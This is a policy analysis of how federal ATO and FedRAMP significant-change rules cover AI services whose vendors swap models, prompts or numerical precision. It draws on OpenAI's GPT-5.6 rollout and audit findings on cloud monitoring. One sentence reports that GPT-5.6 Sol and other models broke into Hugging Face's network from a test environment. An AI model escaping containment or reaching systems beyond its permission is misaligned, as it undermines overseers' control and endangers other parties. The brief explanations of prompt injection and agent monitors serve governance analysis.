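# Reauthorizing government AI systems when the vendor changes the model

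## What an authorization approves and what a vendor can change

US government agencies must approve a computer system before they use it, and a senior official signs to accept the risk. This procedure fits poorly when an agency buys an AI system as a service, because the vendor runs the model on its own machines and can change it after the official has signed.

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI assistant to draft letters telling claimants which documents are missing, how much they will receive and when their right to appeal runs out. Staff test it in the spring and the official approves it. By autumn the letters are shorter and friendlier, and some leave out the appeal deadline. The product's name and login page are the same, and nobody at the agency has changed any settings. Whether the spring approval still covers the autumn letters depends on what the official approved and which part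 of the service changed.

### The approval

Circular A-130, the general federal policy on managing information from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets the basic terms for an authorization to operate (ATO). An ATO is a senior federal official's formal decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk. This authorizing official must be a government employee and is accountable for that risk afterwards. OMB describes the risk broadly, as harm to the agency's mission and reputation, its assets, other organizations and individuals. That seems to include harm to a claimant who misses an appeal because of a bad letter. The official accepts the risk on a much narrower basis, "an agreed-upon set of security and privacy controls", which are safeguards such as login requirements, encryption and audit logs.

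For cloud services, much of the evidence about controls comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which spares each agency from examining the same service from scratch. According to OMB's memorandum on the program, FedRAMP has worked with agencies and outside assessors since 2011 to check services against a common baseline of controls. Agencies have reused the resulting authorizations hundreds of times, across more than 300 services.

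Agencies reuse the evidence, but each still makes its own decision. FedRAMP now calls its own finding a certification. The two kinds of approval are easy to confuse, and FedRAMP (2026) proposed new designations for its own to "clearly separate them from agency Authorizations to Operate" (ATOs). It also tells agencies not to issue an ATO for a cloud service by itself. The benefits agency authorizes its letter-drafting system, which includes its staff accounts, case files and settings as well as the vendor's assistant.

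An ATO should identify the approved use, the information involved, the system's boundary, the required configuration, any restrictions and the conditions for continued use, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*. For an AI system, an official could write a condition that limits staff to one named model version, or one that requires them to stop and retest when the vendor announces a new version. FedRAMP does not ask for either condition, and both would bind only the agency's use, not the vendor.

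Continuous monitoring begins after the authorization is signed. It consists of recurring checks and reports meant to keep the approval justified. OMB explains in a footnote that "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, and that agencies need not formally assess every control every year. For a cloud service, the provider issues periodic reports and the agency reads them. FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* advises agencies to watch how the provider manages change instead of trying to approve each change.

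Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) applied to agencies from July 4 of that year, an agency *must* complete an ATO for any system that uses a certified service, but only *should* review each of the provider's reports for changes that affect the risk it accepted. The agency may not require information beyond what FedRAMP requires unless its head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. That restriction would probably cover a demand for notice of every edit to the assistant's standing instructions.

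### When the approval reopens

Reauthorization is a new decision on a system already in use. Circular A-130 allows two kinds. Scheduled reauthorization is required because the ATO has an end date. An agency with adequate monitoring can instead move a system to what OMB calls ongoing authorization, which has no fixed end date, and reauthorization is then typically event-driven. The official reopens the decision if an event or a significant change raises the security or privacy risk "above the previously agreed-upon agency risk tolerance". FedRAMP quotes this passage of the circular in RFC-0007, a draft standard it released for comment in April 2025.

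That sentence sets two conditions, that an event occurs and that it raises security or privacy risk above a threshold the agency set earlier. A vendor could replace the whole model and meet the first condition without coming near the second. OMB likewise defines a significant change as one likely to affect the security or privacy state of the system, and the version that FedRAMP took from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds the word "substantively".

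FedRAMP is more inclined to leave approvals in place. It argues in RFC-0007 that an agency that authorizes a cloud service already expects the provider to keep improving it, so most significant changes, which FedRAMP grades by size, should not reopen the authorization. It adds that no single agency should block an improvement that others may want. This is reasonable for a storage service, where an improvement for one customer rarely harms another. It is less clearly right for a model that writes prose, since an update that makes the tone friendlier may please most customers but drop the appeal deadlines that the benefits agency needs.

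When an official reopens the decision, OMB permits either a complete review or a targeted review of what changed.

The circular requires a new authorizing official to review the file and, if willing to accept the risk, sign a new decision document. Oddly, a change of model may require no new signature.

### What the vendor can change

Vendors offer models under two kinds of name. A pinned version refers to one fixed model, and Anthropic commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to keeping the underlying model constant for as long as the identifier exists. An alias is a pointer that the vendor can redirect. According to the 2025 text of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved its aliases to the newest version within a week of a release. The format of a name does not reliably show which kind it is, because Anthropic's pinned identifiers included a date only until the Claude 4.6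 generation.

Some model names can't be pinned to a fixed version. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page lists only the alias chat-latest, with no dated version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to that alias on November 24, 2026. The alias follows the newest model in ChatGPT for several groups of subscribers, including Enterprise customers, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Agency staff who work in a chat window, like customers who use the alias, usually get whatever model is current.

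The model is in any case only one of the parts that shape an answer.

| Part of the service | What it is | Would the customer normally see a new version name? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces; the model proper | Yes with a pinned version, no with an alias |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every user's request | No, if the vendor wrote them |
| Safety filters | Separate checks that can block a request or an answer | No |
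| Routing | Rules that send each request to one of several models | No; one product name covers them all |
| Serving software and numerical precision | The programs that run the model, and how finely they round each calculation | No |
| Retrieval sources and tools | Documents, search indexes and programs that the model can consult | No, unless the vendor sells the combination as a new product |

OpenAI's 2026 changelog includes examples from the lower rows of the table. On February 3, the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimizing its serving software and stated that the weights had not changed. It did not report whether any answers had changed. They may not have, but some methods of increasing speed round numbers more coarsely. When two words are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of a letter.

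OpenAI made two fixes to image handling without changing the model names. On March 13 it corrected a small bug in GPT-5.4 and told customers they did not need to do anything. On September 25 it corrected a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna since their release three days earlier, and it recommended that customers with image inputs rerun their evaluations. If the benefits assistant reads scanned pay slips, either fix would have changed the approved system, presumably for the better, and the spring tests would have been run on a slightly different system.

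A vendor can also change filters and sources without changing the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a monitoring system that checks some agent work as it proceeds and can stop a conversation for review. Because these checks run alongside the model, OpenAI could presumably tighten them without renaming anything. OpenAI's healthcare configurations, introduced in November, have their own names. When they search the web, they use a dedicated index of medical sources, and an index can change daily while the configuration's name stays the same.

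OpenAI published all of these changes, so none was a silent change, meaning one that can alter behavior and that the vendor did not tell the customer about. A customer still has to read the changelog, and an agency that buys its assistant from a contractor, which buys the model from OpenAI, may not know the changelog exists.

A pinned version also lasts only until the vendor shuts it down. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down two research models, including their dated versions, on July 23. An agency that had pinned one of them would have had three months to choose a replacement, test it and take the results to its authorizing official.

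### Three meanings of drift

People who run AI systems use "drift" for several situations that call for different responses. A US Department of Defense cybersecurity guide for AI systems (DoD, 2025) lists drift, bias and data poisoning among the threats to deployed models, but does not specify there which situation "drift" refers to.

If the vendor has changed the service in any of the ways listed in the table, the evidence behind the approval describes an earlier system, and the official has grounds to ask for new evidence.

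Users' questions can also change while the service stays the same. If Congress changes an eligibility rule in July, claimants will start asking about the new rule, and staff who tested the assistant on spring cases won't have tested it on those questions. Pinning the model version doesn't help here, and neither does a vendor's promise to give notice of changes, because the vendor hasn't changed anything. The agency has to check whether the assistant's current work still matches the use it approved.

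The same service can also give different responses to identical requests, because a language model normally picks each next word at random from likely candidates, favoring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but customers cannot always adjust it, and OpenAI does not let them adjust it for GPT-6 Astra. Even without this randomness, small rounding differences can change the output, depending on which other requests the servers are processing at the same time.

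This last kind of variation already existed when the official signed the authorization, and a short test can miss it. If the assistant omits the appeal deadline from 2 in every 100 letters, the chance that all 20 letters in a test include it is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. The spring test would probably have missed the problem, and the first bad letter in September would look like the result of a change in the service even though nothing had changed.

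### Security controls and behavior

A security assessment establishes whether safeguards protect data and infrastructure. OMB defines security controls as safeguards that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. By "integrity", OMB means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. A model can therefore draft a poor letter from an intact case file without any breach of integrity in this sense.

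In keeping with the definition, FedRAMP's steps for a first authorization have the agency confirm that staff logins work, that the required logs reach its security monitoring, that security settings stay in place and that staff can handle an incident and recover from it. An assistant that has begun to omit appeal deadlines would pass all of these tests. The central difficulty with using the authorization process to govern AI is that a model's behavior can change while every security control stays intact.

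Policy written for AI services has not closed the gap. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, replaced pre-defined benchmarks with model cards in *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). Model cards are documents that describe a service's intended uses and limitations. FedRAMP's criteria for fast-tracking chat assistants (2025) included single sign-on, role-based access, separation of customer data and proof of demand from agencies, but not the quality of the answers. The first service on FedRAMP's list was ChatGPT Enterprise.

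There are reasons to divide the work this way. Encryption is equally sound whoever uses the service, so one assessment can serve a hundred agencies. But the quality of an answer depends on the task, so a test on benefits letters would be of little use to a weather office. Security staff are also poorly placed to judge whether a letter states the appeal rules correctly.

The Defense Department's guide states, "Authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions about risk. The infrastructure that hosts a model needs an ATO, but the model itself does not. The initial authorization package does include the model's test results. Adding another model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization, but a team must first check it for cybersecurity risk, and the authorizing official makes the final decision. DoD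 expected that its AI office and the owners of each system would probably still have to set standards for how often to monitor performance and how far it may fall.

Circular A-130 gives an authorizing official some support for acting on the missing deadlines. OMB's definition of adequate security includes ensuring that an agency's applications "operate effectively", and the risk that the official accepted includes risk to individuals. One obstacle is that the trigger for reauthorization depends on security or privacy risk. A bigger one is getting the evidence, because nothing in the security process requires anyone to compare the spring letters with the autumn ones and report the differences to the official.

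## FedRAMP's significant-change rules applied to a model update

An authorizing official comparing the spring letters with the autumn ones first has to learn that the vendor changed something. FedRAMP's rules on significant changes determine which changes a cloud provider must report to its agency customers, and when. Providers used to need permission before making a significant change. Under the rules FedRAMP launched in June 2026, they give notice instead, and for most reportable changes they can give it afterwards.

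### From permission to notice

FedRAMP (2018) set out the permission system for services authorized by a joint board of three departments, and said other agencies and providers could use it too. A provider filed a Significant Change Request at least 30 days before the planned change. An independent assessor studied the likely effect on security and wrote a test plan. The provider then implemented the change in a testable form, and the assessor tested it and briefed the board. If the board found the result unacceptable, the provider had to roll back the change. The authorizing official decided whether a change was significant.

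The policy listed many changes as probably significant, including new virtual servers, operating system upgrades, a different scanning tool and any new feature. It also listed new code releases, but a release counted only if the provider's own analysis showed that it would harm security. Providers that added two or three features a month could qualify for a faster route. On that route, an assessor examined two features of the same type in succession and, if the board approved, later features of that type needed only the assessor's signed attestation.

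In April 2025 FedRAMP proposed in RFC-0007 to abandon most of this. It called the request process a "devastating bottleneck" that slowed the government's adoption of new technology, raised the cost of serving agencies and discouraged agencies from sponsoring new services. It also argued that the process made services less secure by delaying improvements, and that it encouraged providers to run separate copies of their products for government.

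The argument about separate government versions matters most for AI. A provider that needs permission to change a shared product can either make all its customers wait or build a government version and let it fall behind. FedRAMP led with this point when it opened the notification process to all providers in February 2026. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), the release removed "one of the largest historical incentives" for government-specific versions. OMB's 2024 memorandum on the program, which FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* quotes, had already called for processes that let providers keep "an agile deployment lifecycle that does not require advance Government approval".

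The 2018 policy partly supports the complaint. For a service that agencies had authorized themselves, "authorizing official" meant each agency's own official, so a provider with 20 agency customers could in principle need 20 approvals for one change. But FedRAMP gave no figures in RFC-0007 for how long approvals took or how many improvements providers had delayed or dropped.

The argument for removing the 30-day wait is strongest for security patches, because each day of delay leaves a known vulnerability open. It is weaker for new models. Agencies have good reason to want them, since they are usually better on average, but the wait also left time to test the new version on the benefits letters, whether or not anyone would have thought to do it. FedRAMP has removed the wait for most changes without adding another step that would prompt such a test.

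### When the new rules apply

FedRAMP certifies services under two schemes. Rev5, the older one, relies mainly on documented plans, while 20x relies mainly on measured outcomes, according to the definitions FedRAMP (2026) adopted with the new rules. FedRAMP introduced the notification process in 20x first, publishing the requirements in June 2025 (FedRAMP changelog, 2026). Rev5 providers could choose it from early 2026, but FedRAMP's *Rev5 Balance Improvement Releases* required them to get concurrence from every active agency customer before switching to a process that no longer needed the agencies' permission.

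The Consolidated Rules for 2026, launched on June 24, make the process compulsory on these dates:

| | 20x services | Rev5 services |
|---|---|---|
| Providers may adopt the process | July 4, 2026 | July 4, 2026 |
| Providers need it for a new certification | July 4, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Providers need it to keep a certification | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Grace period ends | At the first independent assessment that starts after January 1, 2027 | June 1, 2027 |

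In early December 2026, the two systems run side by side. A Rev5 provider that has not switched still follows the process in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, under which it discusses the change with the authorizing official, agrees on a category and waits for approval before adding a model. A 20x provider can add the same model and tell agencies later. The difference won't last long. More than 500 services held Rev5 certifications in March 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), but FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* sets June 11, 2027 as the day the program stops accepting new ones.

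### How a provider classifies a change

The provider classifies its own changes. In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP called the provider "solely responsible" for doing so. The final rules omit that phrase, but they still assign the job to the provider and give agencies no vote. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) lays out the questions in a fixed order:

1. Is the change significant, meaning likely to substantively affect the security or privacy of the system? If it isn't, the notification rules do not apply.
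2. Would it change the certification class of the whole service? Classes run from A to D and mark how much assurance a service offers. Moving between them requires a new assessment, and a notice is not enough.
3. Does it recur regularly and routinely? Then it is a routine recurring change.
4. Is it transformative?
5. If the answer to all the later questions is no, it is adaptive.

Providers check whether a change is routine before checking whether it is transformative, so they classify a change that recurs often enough as routine without asking whether it poses serious new risk. The April 2025 draft told providers to use "the most impactful significant change type that likely applies", but the final rules have no such tie-breaker.

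**Routine recurring changes** are ordinary upkeep that staff carry out during normal duties, without executive approval or a major effect on availability. FedRAMP's examples include adding server capacity, changing firewall rules, tuning performance settings and deploying code with normal fixes and improvements "as part of a regular development cycle". Providers *should not* send formal notices for them. This is sensible for most cloud services, because a large provider makes so many of these changes that reporting each one would make it hard for an agency to find the few reports it needs to read.

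**Adaptive changes** are non-routine changes that pose no substantive security risks requiring in-depth assessment. They need some planning and minimal changes to security plans, and the provider must check afterwards that existing functions and secure settings still work. FedRAMP expects most non-routine changes to be adaptive. The provider must notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing the change and include a summary of any new risks it found.

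Suppose the benefits agency's vendor finishes moving customers to a new model on Monday, March 1, 2027. The notice is due by Monday, March 15. If the agency sends 200 letters each business day, it will have sent about 2,000 by then. Some offices could use the new model for longer before the notice is due, because the deadline is counted from the day the vendor finishes. If the vendor began moving customers in stages on February 1, an office in the first group could use the new model for six weeks before the deadline.

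**Transformative changes** bring substantive security risks that are likely to affect an agency's earlier judgment about risk. Typical signs are that customers have to take on significantly different responsibilities, that the change has its own budget, planning and marketing, or that the provider must rewrite much of its security documentation. Moving a large amount of agency data to another data center is one of FedRAMP's examples. The provider has to report such a change four times:

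- at least 30 business days before it starts, with its initial plans and the likely effects on security;
- at least 10 business days before it starts, with its final plans;
- within 5 business days after it finishes;
- within 5 business days after it completes its checks, with any new risks and any security assessment report.

The vendor must also update its user guides and similar documents within 30 business days after finishing. Thirty business days is about six weeks, long enough for the benefits agency to compare old and new letters if the vendor gave it access to the new version. But the agency can't use those weeks to stop the change. FedRAMP can require a delay or advance approval only as a condition of a corrective action plan or some other agreement. An agency that wants more control has to write it into its own contract.

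The April 2025 draft was stricter than the final rules about transformative changes. It required about as much warning, with providers notifying agencies two weeks before the first of two monthly meetings to discuss the change. But a provider also needed an independent assessor's agreement to proceed, had to describe a rollback plan, and was supposed to opt agencies out automatically where possible. Of these, the final rules keep only a recommendation to engage an assessor when a security decision needs human judgment.

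An opt-out would protect the benefits agency most, because the agency could stay on the old model until it had tested the new one. But even the draft would probably not have provided one, because its opt-out applied to transformative changes, and FedRAMP later decided that adding a model is normally an adaptive change.

### What agencies receive

Each notice must identify the service, the assessor if there is one, and any related vulnerability. The provider must give the change's category and explain why it chose that category, describe the change and the reason for it, and summarize the effect on customers. The notice must also include a timeline for making and checking the change, a copy of the provider's business or security impact analysis, and the approver's name and title.

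None of these items is a model version, a test score or a sample of old and new answers. The summary of customer impact is the most likely place for a warning that answers have become shorter, but a vendor that serves thousands of organizations doesn't know that one of them relies on the last paragraph of a letter to state an appeal deadline. FedRAMP lets providers add whatever they consider relevant, so a vendor could attach the results of its own before-and-after tests, and an agency could at least ask for them.

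Providers choose how to deliver notices, as long as they document the method and make it easy to find. During the trial period, most emailed notices to their agency customers and uploaded a copy to a secure site. Providers must keep 12 months of notices available in both human-readable form and JSON, which programs can process. An agency could easily use the JSON copies to search every notice for the word "model".

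Some of the people who need a notice may not get one. The provider must notify FedRAMP and every agency customer, but FedRAMP's definitions treat notice to other cloud providers as desirable in most cases, not mandatory. If a contractor built the benefits assistant on a vendor's model, these rules may not require the vendor to notify the contractor, and the vendor may not know that the agency is using its model.

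*FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists what providers must now include in their quarterly reports. The items include a list of transformative changes but no matching list of adaptive changes. An official who reads the quarterly report and skips the individual notices could easily miss a new model that was classified as an adaptive change.

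Agencies have even less access to a provider's decision that a change requires no notice. Providers must keep auditable records of how they evaluated each potential significant change and give them to FedRAMP on request. The April 2025 draft would also have opened those records to agencies and their assessors, but the final rule mentions only FedRAMP. If a vendor decides that a new system prompt is not a significant change, the benefits agency will not hear about the prompt and has no right under this rule to see the vendor's reasoning.

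During an emergency or an incident, a provider may make any significant change, including a transformative one, without advance notice. It must then notify everyone, supply the usual materials and complete the appropriate assessment. FedRAMP takes its definition of "incident" from federal law, which covers violations of security or acceptable-use policies and events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. FedRAMP does not define "emergency", so the word has its ordinary meaning.

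A vendor can clearly use the emergency exception if it discovers that its model is showing one customer's files to another. It can probably also use the exception to withdraw a model that gives dangerously bad advice, if "emergency" covers more than security. This seems right, since a vendor shouldn't have to wait six weeks before removing a harmful model. But the replacement may still write different letters, and the exception sets no deadline for the retroactive notice.

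### Five changes to an AI service

FedRAMP gives two examples that concern AI directly, neither of which appeared in its May 2025 draft guidance. "Adding models to existing approved AI services" is an adaptive change if done "without exposing federal customer data to new services". Introducing an AI capability that "impacts federal customer data in a different way" from what the service already does is a transformative change, such as integrating a new third-party service or training on federal customer data. Federal customer data covers whatever an agency or its users supply to the service, but not the provider's own usage statistics.

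In both examples, the category of the change depends on what happens to the agency's data. If claimants' files stay on the same machines under the same protections, changing the model that reads them and writes the letters will usually be an adaptive change at most, because the definition of a significant change depends on security and privacy.

The table applies the rules to five changes that an AI vendor might make.

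| Change | Likely category | Does FedRAMP's text settle it? | When must agencies hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor adds a new model to the approved service | Adaptive | Yes, through its own example, if no new service receives agency data | Within 10 business days after the vendor finishes |
| The vendor puts new weights under an old name | Probably adaptive; possibly routine recurring | No; this is inference | Within 10 business days after, or never |
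| The vendor edits the system prompt | Usually not significant; sometimes adaptive | No; this is inference | Usually never |
| The vendor reduces numerical precision | Probably routine recurring | No; this is inference from a close example | Never |
| The vendor starts using an outside company's model | Transformative if that company receives agency data | Yes, through its own example, on that condition | 30 and 10 business days before, and twice after |

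*A new model.* One of FedRAMP's general tests seems to conflict with its own example about models. FedRAMP treats extensive development and testing, a separate budget and a marketing campaign as signs of a transformative change, and a leading company's new model has all of them. FedRAMP also warned in the 2025 guidance against using its examples as a checklist. Still, the example is specific to models and the test is general, so the example probably settles the ordinary case. The answer could change if the new model brings abilities that the approved service lacked. If the approved model drafts letters from a file and the new one can also open the case system and alter records, the vendor has arguably added a new capability that affects federal data in a different way.

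FedRAMP's example covers adding models but doesn't address a vendor replacing a model's weights under the same name. The nearest adaptive example is swapping a like-for-like component, such as a managed database, where the provider has to adjust some security plans or procedures. A vendor might instead call new weights a normal improvement in a regular development cycle, which would make the change routine. But FedRAMP defines "regularly" as at set intervals and under a documented plan, which excludes a company that releases models whenever they are ready. On a strict reading, most replacements are therefore adaptive, and agencies should receive a notice. Oddly, this reading would give a vendor that replaced its weights on a set day each month a stronger case for not notifying agencies than one that replaced them once a year.

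A vendor would find it hard to defend stopping at the first question on the grounds that new weights don't affect security. Weights help determine how a model responds to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document for the model to follow. If claimants can upload files, a model that is easier to trick puts other people's data at greater risk.

Whether the vendor should give notice of an edited system prompt depends on what the edit does. If the old prompt forbade the assistant to repeat Social Security numbers and the new one does not, the edit plausibly affects privacy and the vendor should give notice. An instruction to be brief and friendly has no obvious effect on security or privacy, so the vendor could add it without telling anyone, even though it could cause the assistant to omit the appeal deadlines.

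FedRAMP's examples of routine changes include "changing or tuning performance configurations for instances or services". That wording was presumably meant for ordinary servers, but it closely fits reducing a model's numerical precision, which means rounding its calculations more coarsely to make it faster. Most such adjustments probably do little harm, but only the vendor can check, and a customer who does not know about the change has no reason to look for problems.

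*An outside model provider.* The text is clearest when claimants' data will go to a company that did not receive it before. Two examples classify this change as transformative: the AI example and one about replacing a critical third-party service that handles much of the information. The text is less clear when a vendor runs another company's model on the vendor's own machines. Amazon's Bedrock offers models from several companies this way, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced federal approvals for models from two of them. If the data never leaves the host's approved service, adding an outside company's model looks adaptive. For the benefits agency, though, this could be the largest of the five changes, because an entirely different model would be writing the letters.

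A vendor could therefore replace the prompt and reduce the precision without notice and still comply with every FedRAMP rule. Both would be silent changes. FedRAMP recommends that vendors send no formal notice for routine changes.

### OpenAI's service and the GPT-5.6 models

OpenAI's government service shows how the rules work for a product whose models change every few months. FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise on its fast-track list in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets customers build OpenAI's models into their own software, had received a Moderate authorization under 20x. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists the certification date as January 9, 2026, which may be the date of the Low authorization that OpenAI had planned to complete first.

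Agencies could use OpenAI's most powerful models, including GPT-5.5, in the approved environment. OpenAI said it would keep expanding the supported features through the Significant Change Notification process. It also told agencies that their use was subject to their own policies and authorization decisions.

OpenAI released the first new generation, the three GPT-5.6 models Sol, Terra and Luna, to the public on July 9, less than eleven weeks later. A company spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW, for its article *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, that federal customers had access one day later under the existing FedRAMP-accredited product. A source familiar with the matter said that certifications "apply to the cloud service offering", which here means ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform. On that view, OpenAI did not need a new certification for GPT-5.6, and the classification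 above gives the same result.

Nextgov/FCW reported in early August that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had made several of the models available to all its staff by late July. A few weeks before the report, GPT-5.6 Sol and other OpenAI models had broken into the network of the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment.

The dates suggest that OpenAI classified the change as adaptive rather than transformative. The rules in force during the 20x pilot had the same deadlines as the final version, although they let participants phase the process in. For a transformative change, OpenAI would have had to send agencies its initial plans in late May to meet the July 10 date. It didn't unveil GPT-5.6 until late June, and then only to selected partners. It could have told agencies in confidence a month earlier, but that seems less likely. If the change was adaptive and OpenAI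 finished it on July 10, the notice was due by July 24. HHS staff could have started using the models shortly before or after their department received the notice.

OpenAI has not published a change notice for GPT-5.6, and FedRAMP does not require it to. The public therefore doesn't know whether OpenAI sent one, what category it chose, or what it told agencies about differences from GPT-5.5. There is also no public record of any agency comparing the two models on its own work before its staff began using the new one. HHS received the models roughly two weeks after they became available to federal customers, and it may have spent that time on tests or only on configuring accounts.

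The Commerce Department approved the public launch of GPT-5.6 after weeks of government testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Until then, OpenAI could offer the model only to about 20 partners, each of which the government had approved by name. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the government and the companies as negotiating access to such models case by case. The testing informed a decision about whether to release the model to the public. It was separate from FedRAMP and did not replace an agency's own authorization. A model that is safe enough to release may still be worse than its predecessor at drafting benefits letters.

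OpenAI's public documentation gives agencies only a rough idea of which models they have. An earlier version of its help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* said the government API provided "the latest model family" and snapshots (fixed versions) as OpenAI released them, but not legacy models. An agency that had tested GPT-5.5 could therefore have pinned it, but only until OpenAI classified it as legacy.

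FedRAMP's rules include an example of adding models, but none of their examples covers retiring one. An agency can keep using its current model when the vendor adds another, but it has to switch when the vendor retires the model it uses.

By late November the help page instead listed all "flagship" GPT models available to commercial API customers, which presumably includes the GPT-6 generation. The page does not name the individual models, so OpenAI could add one without editing the page. OpenAI also warns there that commercial release announcements do not necessarily apply to the FedRAMP versions, since features and models may reach them at different times. An agency that follows the commercial changelog will therefore learn that a model exists, but not when its own staff will start receiving answers from it.

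The service is still in transition to the final rules. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that OpenAI held only a pilot certification at the Moderate level, now called Class C, in early November, when Perplexity had just become the first company with a full one. If the ordinary 20x dates apply to pilot certifications, OpenAI must follow the final rules from January 1, 2027, with a grace period until its next independent assessment.

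Agencies can find out more than the public can. OpenAI keeps its authorization evidence in an online portal, and agencies can request access by email. Under both the pilot and the final rules, a provider must keep the past 12 months of change notices with that evidence. An authorizing official at HHS could ask for the GPT-5.6 notice, read OpenAI's reason for the category it chose, and compare the notice's date with the day staff received the models. If the portal contains no notice, the official could ask FedRAMP to request OpenAI's record of how it evaluated the change.

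## Where cloud continuous monitoring has failed

HHS officials can ask for OpenAI's notice about GPT-5.6, but they have to think to ask. For several years, auditors have checked whether agencies read what their cloud vendors send them. The auditors' findings are about cloud security in general, not AI, but the same staff would have to find time to read a notice about a new model.

### What monitoring consists of

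Most continuous monitoring is a flow of documents from the vendor to the agency.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who should read it |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of the service for known security flaws | The provider | Every agency that uses the service |
| A list of unresolved weaknesses, with planned fixes and dates | The provider, monthly, for its service; the agency, for its own part | The agency |
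| A yearly assessment of security controls | Usually an outside firm that the provider hires and pays | The agency |
| Audit logs, which record who did what in the system | The provider's and the agency's software | The agency's security staff |
| Scans and checks of the agency's own accounts and settings | The agency | The agency's security staff |

Agencies are responsible for reviewing the monthly list and the yearly results, according to *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security* (2026), a study by the council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE). The benefits agency might learn from one month's list that 40 of its vendor's servers lack a patch and that the vendor has promised to install it by the 30th, but the list would not show that the letters had become shorter.

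FedRAMP monitors cloud providers only enough to judge whether they still qualify for its certification. In its current guidance, it warns agencies, "Do not expect FedRAMP or other agencies to monitor these systems for you!" An agency that neglects monitoring must accept the risk, and FedRAMP says auditors commonly criticize agencies for this neglect.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed 24 large agencies for *Cloud Computing Security*, published in December 2019. Fifteen reported using cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP, and one agency used 90 such services. GAO also checked ten systems at four agencies for test results on up to 24 security controls each. Only three systems had complete summaries of the results. One system run by the General Services Administration (GSA), FedRAMP's parent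 agency, was missing results for 17 controls.

Another 2019 finding resembles the problem of the autumn letters. For five of the ten systems, the agencies could not fully show that the authorizing official had approved the security plan. They had the signed letters approving the original plans but no record that the official had reviewed later changes.

GAO measured monitoring more directly in two later audits, *Cloud Security* (2023) and *Cybersecurity* (2026). It checked whether each agency carried out a monitoring plan, read the provider's reports, used tools to find vulnerabilities in its own part of the system, and reviewed audit logs.

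| | 2023 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor, Treasury | State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs, Small Business Administration |
| Systems examined | 15 | 8 |
| Systems fully monitored | 3 | 3 |
| Systems whose provider reports the agency fully reviewed | 6 | 6 |

In 2023, the most common gap was in reviewing the provider's reports. Agencies fell short on this for nine of the 15 systems. For four of those, including all three at Agriculture, they showed no evidence of any review. Labor had a checklist for one system, but it wasn't specific to the cloud services the system used.

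The 2026 gaps were more varied. State could not show that it had reviewed the reports for one system, and officials said the responsible teams had moved in a reorganization. Veterans Affairs read its providers' reports but gave no evidence of collecting or reviewing the audit logs its own directive requires. The Small Business Administration had a monitoring plan for one system but did not show that it had carried it out.

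The higher 2026 score for reading reports may not be a trend, because GAO looked at different agencies each time and neither sample represents the whole government. GAO also marks an agency down if it did the work but kept no proof, so some of these systems probably received more attention than their ratings suggest.

Agencies also have more to read now. The 24 large agencies increased their FedRAMP authorizations by about 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2023, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). Nine of them still reported using services outside the program.

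Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, found similar lapses. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) examined a nonrandom sample of five systems that ran on three commercial cloud services, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon didn't check risks before authorizing cloud services, watchdog finds* (2023). The officials who authorized the systems had not reviewed all the required documents because, according to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), they thought the cloud services' existing FedRAMP and Defense Department authorizations were sufficient. They also failed to review all the documents when they periodically reassessed their approvals.

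DoD OIG recommended that the officials reevaluate all five authorizations. MeriTalk reported that the Army and Navy agreed, while the Air Force agreed to update its guidance but did not say whether it would reevaluate the authorizations. DoD OIG lists the Air Force recommendation as still open.

CIGIE reviewed 35 oversight reports from 2014 to 2024, and ten of them described failures of continuous monitoring. The Department of Labor did not always review its cloud providers as often as its own policy required. The Internal Revenue Service was not conducting the required monitoring reviews for one cloud platform. CIGIE did not check whether the agencies have since fixed these problems, so its study is better evidence of how monitoring fails than of how often it fails today.

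### Microsoft's government cloud

In July 2025, the investigative news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for about a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who work with its most sensitive unclassified data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore had its foreign engineers send their commands to "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the commands into the system.

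Many escorts could not judge what they were entering. A job advertisement offered pay starting at $18 an hour and listed specific technical skills as desirable but not required. At one staffing company, about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of the escorts said. ProPublica did not establish that any of the engineers had attacked a government system.

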